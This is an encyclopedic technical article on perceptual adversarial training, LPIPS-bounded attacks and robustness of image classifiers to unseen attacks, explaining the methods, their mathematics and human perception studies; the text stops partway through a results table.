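# Perceptual adversarial training and variation regularization: robustness of image classifiers to attacks not seen in training

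## Background: attacks, bounds and the problem of the unseen attack

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) and variation regularization are methods for training image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". Both aim to make the classifier withstand deliberate tampering with the picture, including kinds of tampering not used in training. PAT trains on images altered within a limit set by a learned measure of visual similarity. Variation regularization adds a training penalty that grows with how much an allowed alteration can change the network's outputs.

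Both methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them wrong. Typically, the original and altered images look the same to a person, but a classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered one, often with high confidence.

### Threat models and bounds

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little until someone specifies what the attacker may do. That specification is the threat model, the set of changes to an input that an attacker is allowed to make. Most threat models consist of a distance and a limit on it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the set for an image $x$ as all valid images $z$ with

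$$d(x, z) \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker succeeds by finding a $z$ in this set that the classifier misclassifies. The bound $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation the threat model allows, measured in the threat model's unit of distance.

Two distances dominate the literature. A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes the $i$-th number by $\delta_i$, then

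$$L_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

If an image consists of four numbers and they change by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0, the L2 distance is 0.05 and the L-infinity distance is 0.04. If all four numbers change by 0.04 instead, the L-infinity distance is still 0.04, but the L2 distance rises to 0.08.

The two measures differ much more on real images. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 in all. The usual L-infinity bound is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. An attacker who changes every number by that much covers an L2 distance of about 1.7. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), the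 paper that introduced PAT, uses an L2 bound of 1 for the same pictures, which would exclude this attack. But that L2 bound allows an attacker to change a single number from 0 to 1, about thirty times what the L-infinity bound permits, so neither bound allows every change that the other does.

Neither distance matches human perception very closely. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel produces a large L2 distance, even though people see the same picture.

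### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: the model learns from images that the trainer has already attacked. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big[\max_{z\,\in\,x+\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, z, y)\Big].$$

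Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ for an image and its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, so $x+\mathcal{S}$ contains every altered image $z$ that the attacker can make from $x$. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the altered image with the highest loss. The outer minimization is the trainer's choice of parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible.

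Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity bound each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker changes every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the bound if the step took it outside. After several such steps, the trainer updates the model on the altered image with its original label, then goes on to the next batch. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tested.

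If the inner maximum is small, no allowed perturbation fools the model, but this guarantee covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues chose an L-infinity ball for $\mathcal{S}$ and named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a topic for future research.

### Attacks that go beyond pixel noise

Under an L2 or L-infinity bound, the attacker may change each pixel value independently of its neighbours. This usually produces fine-grained noise, which becomes visible unless the bound is small. Several other attacks coordinate the changes across pixels, which lets the attacker make much larger ones.

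StAdv, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, moves the colours in an image instead of altering them directly. Each pixel of the new image has a small displacement vector that points to the place in the original where its colour comes from. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack blends the colours of the four nearest. The attacker searches for displacements that cause an error, with a penalty for moving neighbouring pixels differently, so that the image bends smoothly. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time against two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks.

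The elastic attack is a variant for larger pictures. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, cap each displacement at a fixed bound and blur the field of displacements to make it smooth before they warp the image. Their JPEG attack alters the image in the form that JPEG compression uses. JPEG divides an image into small patches and describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The attacker changes the strength of each wave by at most $\varepsilon$ and converts the result back to pixels, so a change to one wave affects the whole patch.

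ReColorAdv, described in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), recolours an image by applying one smooth function to every pixel, so pixels that share a colour all change to the same new colour. The attacker sets the function's values on a grid of colours and interpolates between them. No colour may move further than a set bound, and similar colours should move in similar ways. Because this preserves outlines and shading, Laidlaw and Feizi could let each channel shift by about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and still call the results almost indistinguishable from the originals. Their preferred version uses a bound of 0.06 in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences.

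Other attacks make even larger changes to colour or texture. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), objected that people spot such images easily. They took a network that colours black-and-white photographs and steered it towards plausible colours that mislead the classifier. In one of their examples, the road under a car turns from grey to blue and the classifier reports a tench, a fish often photographed against blue or green. Their companion attack transfers texture from a picture of another class. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), a later paper on colour attacks, colour changes usually look more natural than texture changes.

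These attacks all change an image on a large scale. Recolouring a road, for example, changes the affected pixel values by a large and nearly uniform amount, whereas pixel noise makes small changes that vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Training on pixel noise therefore gives a network few examples that resemble a recoloured road.

### The unseen attack

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The network classified 49.0% of test images correctly under L-infinity attack at the same bound, but only 4.8% under StAdv, which was not used in its training. An ordinarily trained network scored zero under both attacks. A network trained on StAdv also failed against the attack it had not been trained on, with 53.9% accuracy under StAdv and 0.1% under L-infinity perturbations.

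Researchers call the attack used in training the source threat model and the attack used at test time the target. Robustness transfers better between some pairs than others. The same L-infinity model kept 54.5% accuracy against ReColorAdv, more than against the attack it was trained on. Laidlaw and Feizi had seen a similar pattern in 2019 and suggested that it arises because noise and recolouring both change pixel values in place, whereas StAdv moves features from one pixel to another.

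The term "unforeseen" attack comes from Kang and colleagues, who define it as an attack that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. In their practical example, online advertisers perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. They introduced ImageNet-UA, a set of six attacks that developers should use only for testing, and found that L-infinity training generalized poorly to them.

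Kang and colleagues ran these tests on ImageNet-100, because adversarial training on the full ImageNet photograph collection takes too much computation. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ordered by their identifiers in the dictionary database WordNet. A third dataset, ImageNette, has only ten ImageNet classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart, such as church, parachute and golf ball. Bounds do not transfer between datasets. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Laidlaw and colleagues' medium L2 bound is about 4.7 on ImageNet-100 (1,200 on the 0-to-255 scale), compared with 1 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

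### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test images. It is 86.8% for the L-infinity model above and 94.8% for the ordinarily trained one. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The 49.0% and 4.8% above are robust accuracies.

Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. It cannot exceed the model's lowest accuracy under a single attack in the set, and it is often lower because different attacks succeed on different images. This model's union accuracy is 1.0% for the set of L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

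Unseen mean accuracy is the average robust accuracy over the attacks that were absent from training. The model scores 19.2% on L2, 4.8% on StAdv and 54.5% on ReColorAdv, which average 26.2%, but Laidlaw and colleagues report 19.6%. Their figure matches the average when it also includes the model's score of zero on LPA, an attack bounded by the perceptual distance that PAT trains on. Including LPA follows their definition, since it is unseen for this model. A PAT model has trained against attacks bounded by this distance, so its average leaves LPA out, and comparing the two averages somewhat favours PAT.

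All the robust accuracy figures also depend on how well the attack searches for adversarial examples. If the search fails, the image counts as correctly classified even though an adversarial example may lie within the bound, so measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness. A well-known cause of failure is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't guide the attack towards adversarial examples and the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 defence whose outputs were so large that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

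Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss function that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, also uses the model's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for their L2 and L-infinity results. Their StAdv and ReColorAdv results each rest on a single attack, so they are more likely to overestimate robustness.

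### Imperceptible and unrestricted attacks

If a list of known attacks will always be incomplete, a defender can instead try to describe everything an attacker might do. One of two ways to do this is the perceptual threat model, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as all changes that people cannot see. An altered image $\tilde{x}$ belongs to it when $d^*(x,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon^*$, where $d^*$ is how different two images look to humans and $\varepsilon^*$ is the threshold at which people notice a difference.

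The unrestricted threat model is wider because it allows visible changes as long as the true class stays the same. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on these terms, in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles or abstain. An attacker could submit any picture, without having to stay close to an original, and won if every human judge agreed on the class and the model confidently gave the other one. The unrestricted model allows an attacker to paste a conspicuous sticker over part of a photograph, which the perceptual threat model excludes.

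The meaning of "unrestricted adversarial example" has since changed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an adversarial example that escapes pixel-distance bounds and that people also rate as no more modified than ordinary images, within a small tolerance. None of the six attacks in its study of 346 participants met this standard. Three were colour attacks and three were built on image generators. The older definition allows visible changes, so it suits most colour and texture attacks better. A classifier that resisted every invisible change could still misclassify a visibly altered image, such as the car on the blue road.

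PAT is meant to cover the perceptual threat model. Computing $d^*$ would require asking people about every candidate image, so Laidlaw and colleagues instead use LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images.

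## How perceptual adversarial training works

### LPIPS, step by step

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer outputs a grid of positions, usually coarser than the picture, with a list of numbers called activations at every position. Each number in the list belongs to a different channel, which responds to one kind of pattern, such as a diagonal edge in an early layer or fur in a late one.

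*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) found that distances between a neural network's activations agree with people's judgements of image similarity better than distances between pixels do. Its measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares activations at several layers.

Laidlaw and colleagues begin by choosing the layers. In AlexNet, a small image network from 2012, they use the activations after each of the first five ReLU functions, which set negative numbers to zero. In ResNet-50 they use the outputs of the four main groups of layers. They then normalize across channels: at each position, they divide the list of activations by its L2 length, so that every list has length 1. Write $\hat g_l(x)$ for the normalized activations of layer $l$, and $w_l$ and $h_l$ for the width and height of its grid.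 Dividing each layer by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$ and joining the results gives one long vector,

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\;\ldots,\;\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),$$

and the LPIPS distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two such vectors:

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

In a network with one layer, one position and two channels, one image might produce the activations (3, 4) and a second image (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so they normalize to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.04+0.04}$, or about 0.28. A third image with activations (6, 8) also normalizes to (0.6, 0.8), so its distance from the first is zero. LPIPS depends on the relative sizes of the activations at a position, not on their overall strength. Two images at distance zero may therefore have different activations,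 and later layers, which receive the activations before normalization, can respond to them differently.

Dividing by layer size turns the sum over positions into an average. Suppose the layer has a 2-by-2 grid and the activations change from (3, 4) to (4, 3) at only one of the four positions. After normalization, that position contributes 0.08, so the squared distance is 0.08/4 = 0.02 and the distance is 0.14. If all four positions change, the distance is 0.28, the same as for a layer with a single position. Without the division, an early layer with thousands of positions would contribute far more to the distance than a late layer with a few dozen.

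Zhang and colleagues published a different version, which multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements and adds up squared distances without taking the square root at the end. With all weights set to 1, their formula gives 0.08 for the toy pair instead of 0.28, so the same bound means different things in the two versions. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights to avoid needing a dataset of human judgements. This probably did little harm, because when Zhang and colleagues tested three networks on the output of real image-processing software, the weights raised agreement with human judges by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

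With AlexNet's five layers, the distance cannot exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so two normalized lists can be at most $\sqrt 2$ apart. The bounds in Laidlaw and colleagues' work mostly lie between 0.25 and 1.

### The threat model and the attacker's problem

The neural perceptual threat model consists of all images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for an image $\tilde x$ with

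$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack. The network that supplies $\phi$ may be $f$ itself or a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded in the first case and externally bounded in the second.

To search for such an image, the attacker maximizes a loss within the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues use a margin loss,

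$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)=\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the score the classifier gives to class $i$. If "dog" is correct and scores 5 while the best wrong class scores 3, the loss is −2. The attack has succeeded once the loss is above zero.

Both steps of projected gradient descent are simple under an L2 or L-infinity bound. The best small change to the image follows the gradient (L2) or its sign (L-infinity), and the projection shortens the perturbation (L2) or clips each value (L-infinity). Neither step is this simple under an LPIPS bound. LPIPS computes distance with a neural network, so the set of allowed images has an irregular shape in pixel space, and no formula gives the allowed image nearest to one outside the set. Laidlaw and colleagues developed attacks that handle this in different ways.

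### Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) keeps the two-part structure of ordinary PGD and approximates each part. Consider a small change $\delta$ to the current image. To first order, $\phi(x+\delta)\approx\phi(x)+J\delta$, where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how strongly each entry of $\phi$ responds to each pixel value. The LPIPS length of the step is then about $\|J\delta\|_2$. The loss changes by about $(\nabla\hat f)^\top\delta$, where $\hat f(x)$ is short for $\mathcal L(f(x),y)$. The best step of LPIPS length $\eta$ therefore solves

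$$\max_\delta\;(\nabla\hat f)^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta.$$

At the solution, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint. The first is $\nabla\hat f$. Squaring the constraint gives $\delta^\top J^\top J\delta\le\eta^2$, whose left side has the gradient $2J^\top J\delta$. Hence, for some number $\mu$,

$$J^\top J\,\delta=\mu\,\nabla\hat f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=\mu\,(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\hat f.$$

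Choosing $\mu$ so that the step has exactly the LPIPS length $\eta$ gives

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\hat f}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\hat f\|_2}.$$

The factor $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ enlarges the step in directions where LPIPS changes slowly and shrinks it where LPIPS changes fast. For example, if an image has two pixel values that affect the loss equally, but LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to the second, a step along the plain gradient changes both by the same amount, and nearly all of its LPIPS length comes from the second. The step given by the formula changes the first value a hundred times as much as the second and raises the loss about five times as much for the same LPIPS length. If LPIPS were equally sensitive to every pixel value, the formula would reduce to the usual L2 step along the gradient.

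Computing this exactly is out of the question for real pictures. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so $J^\top J$ would have more than 22 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve $J^\top J\delta=\nabla\hat f$ approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which never needs the matrix itself, only its product with one vector $v$ after another. They obtain $Jv$ by nudging the image a tiny distance along $v$ and measuring the change,

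$$Jv\approx\frac{\phi(x+hv)-\phi(x)}{h},\qquad h=0.001,$$

and multiply the result by $J^\top$ with backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in any neural network. They stop after five rounds of conjugate gradient and rescale the result to the length $\eta$.

If the step takes the image outside the bound, PPGD brings it back with one of two methods. The first, based on Newton's method for finding roots, treats the distance as linear near the current image and calculates how far to move against the distance's gradient to get slightly below $\varepsilon$. It repeats this until the image is within the bound, which usually takes two or three steps. The second, bisection, searches the straight line between the original and the attacked image, halving the interval ten times to find where the line crosses the bound. Newton's method is meant to find an allowed image close to the attacked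 one, whereas bisection scales down the whole perturbation and may weaken the attack more.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) lets the image leave the bound during the search and charges a price for it. It maximizes

$$\mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Inside the bound, the second term is zero and the attack only raises the loss. Outside, the penalty grows by $\lambda$ per unit of LPIPS distance. If moving further out raises the loss by 3 per unit, leaving the bound increases the attack's objective when $\lambda=1$ but decreases it when $\lambda=10$. A value that is far too high also weakens the attack, because the penalty dominates every step that starts outside the bound. The attack then mostly moves back toward the bound instead of searching for an image with higher loss at the same distance.

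The right $\lambda$ differs from image to image, so LPA searches for it. LPA starts with $\lambda$ at 0.01 and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the image is outside the bound after a round, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 for the next one. It runs five rounds, so $\lambda$ can reach 100. If the final image is still outside the bound, LPA projects it back inside.

Each step follows the gradient of the penalized loss, scaled to a chosen LPIPS length. Call the gradient, normalized to L2 length 1, $\hat\Delta$. The attack first makes a trial move of length $h=0.1$ in this direction and measures how much LPIPS distance it covers per unit of pixel distance:

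$$m=\frac{d(\tilde x,\;\tilde x+h\hat\Delta)}{h}.$$

The actual step is $(\eta/m)\hat\Delta$. For example, if the trial move covers an LPIPS distance of 0.05, then $m=0.5$, and a step of LPIPS length 0.2 requires a pixel distance of 0.4. The step length $\eta$ shrinks during each round from about $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/10$, so the attack moves far at first and makes fine adjustments later.

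LPA thus corrects only the length of the step, whereas PPGD also corrects its direction. LPA was still the stronger attack on a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with PAT on ImageNet-100. With an AlexNet bound of 0.5 and Newton's projection for both attacks, the network's accuracy was 28.7% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA. A likely reason is that PPGD has to return to the allowed set after every step, while LPA can pass through images outside the set on the way to a better one inside it.

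The choice of projection method also affects attack strength. Replacing Newton's method with bisection raised accuracy from 28.7% to 45.2% under PPGD and from 2.4% to 4.2% under LPA. But when the classifier itself supplied the distance, bisection gave the stronger attack. Laidlaw and colleagues are inconsistent in their appendix about which method they used for their main results. They name Newton's method in the main text, and the 2.4% in their main ImageNet-100 comparison matches the run that used it.

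### Fast-LPA and the training step

Adversarial training attacks almost every image in every pass through the data, and LPA is too slow for that. PAT therefore uses a simpler version called Fast-LPA. Instead of searching over $\lambda$, Fast-LPA makes a single round of ten steps and raises $\lambda$ steadily from about 1 to 10. It also omits the final projection. It keeps LPA's starting noise, shrinking step length and the trial move that sets the scale.

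These omissions make Fast-LPA unsuitable for measuring robustness. Without the projection, some of its images lie outside the bound, and an error on such an image doesn't show that the model fails within the bound. An evaluator who discards those images counts the model as robust on the corresponding inputs, even if an adversarial example exists within the bound. A single schedule for $\lambda$ also finds fewer adversarial examples than a search would. Training only needs difficult images near the originals, so images slightly outside the bound are still useful. They make the effective training bound somewhat larger than the nominal one.

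The PAT objective has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, with the LPIPS distance in place of the pixel distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_{ce}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

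In each training step on CIFAR-10, the trainer draws a batch of 50 images and runs the classifier on them unaltered. For each image the classifier gets right, Fast-LPA adds a little random noise, takes its ten steps and returns an altered version. Images the classifier gets wrong stay as they are. The trainer then updates the classifier's parameters on the mixed batch, as in ordinary adversarial training. When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from scratch against the updated classifier.

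PAT can be set to attack only the images that the classifier already gets right. Laidlaw and colleagues adopted this option because PAT otherwise lowered accuracy on clean images too much, and it also saves computation. A model that can't yet recognize a clean picture of a truck has little to learn from an attacked one. When they attacked every image instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.4% to 74.5%, but robustness, measured by union accuracy, rose from 21.9% to 26.8%.

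Two other methods have the same or a similar abbreviation, but neither limits the attacker by a perceptual distance. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses PAT for a method that raises the probability that a classifier withstands perturbations drawn at random around an image. The method uses squared L2 distance and gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) introduces Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), which adds a term to existing training methods to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Its main CIFAR-10 experiments use L-infinity perturbations.

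### Which network measures the distance

In externally bounded PAT, a separate network computes the LPIPS distance. Its weights stay fixed while the classifier trains, so the distance between any two images does not change. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet as this network. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, they first trained it on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.

Self-bounded PAT measures distance with the same classifier it is training, so the distance between two images changes as the model learns. Each parameter update changes $\phi$, and therefore which images lie within the fixed bound $\varepsilon$. With a bound of 0.5, for example, a recoloured photograph might start inside it, at a distance of 0.4 from its original, and end up outside it at 0.6, or its distance might shrink instead.

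A self-bounded network could in principle reach a low training loss without becoming robust. If its activations changed sharply in response to tiny pixel changes, almost no altered image would stay within the bound. The usual update doesn't directly push the network in that direction, because it treats the altered images as fixed and only accounts for how the loss on them depends on the parameters. Self-bounded models also resist attacks that aren't bounded by their own activations, including L2 and spatial attacks, so the bound evidently doesn't collapse in practice. During the first few passes through the data, the network's activations are close to random, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS from an untrained network still follows human judgements better than L2 distance does, so even the earliest training attacks have some perceptual basis.

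The two variants also need different bounds, because the distance between two images depends on the network used to measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues generated L2, L-infinity, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples on CIFAR-10 and measured their distance from the originals. The average was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 trained with PAT. They set the training bound to 1 for the AlexNet version and 0.5 for the self-bounded one. The average test attack therefore exceeded the training bound by 13% for the AlexNet version and 76% for the self-bounded one, so a comparison of the two at these settings partly reflects their different bounds.

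For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues almost always use attacks bounded by AlexNet distance, whichever variant they trained. A self-bounded attack measures distance with the model's own activations, which makes scores hard to compare across models. It can also make a model look more robust than it is. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet distances tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so they paired a self-bounded attack at 0.25 with an AlexNet-bounded one at 0.5. The PAT-trained model kept 39.6% accuracy under the stronger self-bounded version of LPA, but only 2.4% under the AlexNet-bounded attack. Some of this gap may come from the rough conversion between the scales, but it is so large that the model is probably vulnerable to many changes that are small by AlexNet's distance and large by its own.

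### Attacking the activations directly

PPGD and LPA are difficult mostly because they have to find an actual image whose activations are close enough to the original's. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) introduced relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which drops that requirement and perturbs the activations directly.

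Suppose first that the distance uses a single layer. Let $\phi(x)$ now be the activations at that layer and $h$ the rest of the network, so that $f(x)=h(\phi(x))$. The original problem is to find a pixel change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on $h(\phi(x+\delta))$ while $\phi(x+\delta)$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $\phi(x)$. The relaxed problem is

$$\max_{u}\;\mathcal L_{ce}\big(h(\phi(x)+u),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

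where $u$ is a change to the activations that need not correspond to any picture. The bound is now an ordinary L2 ball, and projecting onto it only means shortening $u$ when it is too long. With several layers, the attack adds a separate perturbation at each. Because the network in training supplies the activations, the weights from the original LPIPS no longer fit, and Kireev and colleagues set a bound for each layer by hand. They compute all the perturbations in a single gradient step.

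The relaxed attacker can make any change to the activations that an attacker could make by altering the image within the bound, and can also produce activations that no image produces. The relaxed worst case is therefore at least as bad as the original one. Training against it could waste effort on impossible cases, but the results show little sign of this. Under LPA on CIFAR-10, RLAT models were more robust than models trained with PAT. However, Kireev and colleagues had tuned both methods for a different purpose, and their PAT model had a smaller bound than usual and a clean accuracy of 93.4%, so these results don't show how RLAT compares with PAT trained at its usual bound.

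RLAT was meant to resist common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, which degrade an image at random rather than in the direction that hurts the classifier most. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for PAT, 83.4% for L2 adversarial training and 74.6% for ordinary training. Most of the gain over ordinary training so came from adversarial training itself, and the perceptual element added less than a percentage point over L2 training. The margins were smaller on ImageNet-100, where RLAT reached 48.8%, L2 training 48.4% and ordinary training 47.5%.

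### Newer perceptual distances

LPIPS dates from 2018, and researchers have since built distances on larger networks. Many of these distances start from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. DreamSim, one of the best known, fine-tunes such networks on human judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. Laidlaw and colleagues note that their attacks and defences would also work with other neural distances. A trainer would only need to replace $\phi$ and choose a new bound.

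But measuring distance with CLIP's image encoder instead of LPIPS would considerably change the set of allowed images. LPIPS compares two pictures position by position, in both early and late layers. CLIP's encoder condenses a picture into one vector that mainly reflects its content, so bounding the distance between two such vectors would probably allow large changes in layout, colour or texture as long as the content stayed recognizable. This would be closer to the unrestricted threat model, and might suit colour and texture attacks better than LPIPS does.

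Nobody appears to have published a classifier trained within a DreamSim or CLIP bound. One obstacle is that these distances are themselves vulnerable to attack. *LipSim* (2023) reports that perturbations too small to see moved 500 ImageNet images an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from the originals, a large value on that scale. A DreamSim bound below 0.6 would exclude such perturbations, so a model trained within it would not be trained on them.

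Recent work mostly runs in the opposite direction and uses adversarial training to improve the distance. A common tool is FARE, a 2024 method for making image encoders robust. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), which applies it to encoders for models that predict how an environment will change, gives its objective as

$$\min_{\mathcal E}\;\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\Big[\max_{x_\delta\in C_x}\big\|\mathcal E(x_\delta)-\mathcal E_{orig}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

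Here $\mathcal E$ is the encoder being trained, $\mathcal E_{orig}$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder, and $C_x$ is the set of perturbed versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The attacker tries to move the encoder's output as far as possible from the original encoder's output for the clean image, and training updates the encoder to reduce that distance. PAT uses the distance between features to limit the attacker, whereas in FARE the attacker maximizes that distance and $C_x$ sets the limit. FARE also needs no labels, because the frozen encoder supplies the target.

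*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies FARE to CLIP and then fine-tunes the model on human similarity judgements. The resulting distance performs about as well as DreamSim on clean images and withstands attack much better. It would suit PAT better than DreamSim as a bound, because it would be harder for an attacker to inflate the distance between two images that look alike.

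*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) goes further by replacing a general measure of similarity with one that depends on the classification task, called the Projected Displacement threat. It uses the training data to estimate the boundaries between classes and measures perturbations relative to them. Equally large pixel changes can therefore receive very different threat values, depending on their direction and the original image. A bound on the threat could permit a conspicuous change that keeps an image well within its class but forbid a smaller one that moves it close to another class. How to train a classifier against this threat is left as an open problem for other researchers.

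## Does the distance match what people see? Human studies and attacks on the metric

Training within an LPIPS bound covers the perceptual threat model only if LPIPS distance matches what people notice. If the LPIPS distance is large for a change that nobody can see, the bound excludes an attack that PAT ought to cover. The classifier also trains on images outside the threat model if an obvious change has a small LPIPS distance.

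### The study behind PAT

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well the distance matches what people see, using paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an attacked version of it, in random order. Each image stayed on screen for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and the participant then answered "same" or "different". Zhang and colleagues had used the same procedure when they introduced LPIPS.

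The study covered seven attacks, each at a small, a medium and a large bound. The images for each attack were generated using a classifier adversarially trained against that attack. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. That is about 670 answers per combination of attack and bound, although the paper also gives a figure of about 1,000. Some pairs contained the same image twice, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

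Identical pairs catch participants who report differences everywhere, but not those who click "same" without looking. Careless "same" answers would make every attack seem less visible than it is. Fazlija and colleagues screened participants more strictly. Of the 599 people they invited, all of whom had said they were not colour-blind, 104 failed a colour-vision test, some apparently through inattention, and another 117 failed a test of whether they understood the task. Laidlaw and colleagues describe no colour-vision test, which matters most for their figures on ReColorAdv.

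The viewing conditions also affect the results. Participants looked for only one second, too briefly to notice some changes they would have found with more time. But they could compare the attacked image with the original, which makes changes easier to spot and which people can't do when they come across an attacked image in ordinary life.

### How visible the attacks were

The table gives the share of "different" answers at each bound. The last column gives each attack's success rate at the medium bound against the classifier trained to resist it. L-infinity and L2 bounds are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

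| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound | Success at medium bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) | 44.3% |
| L2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) | 59.0% |
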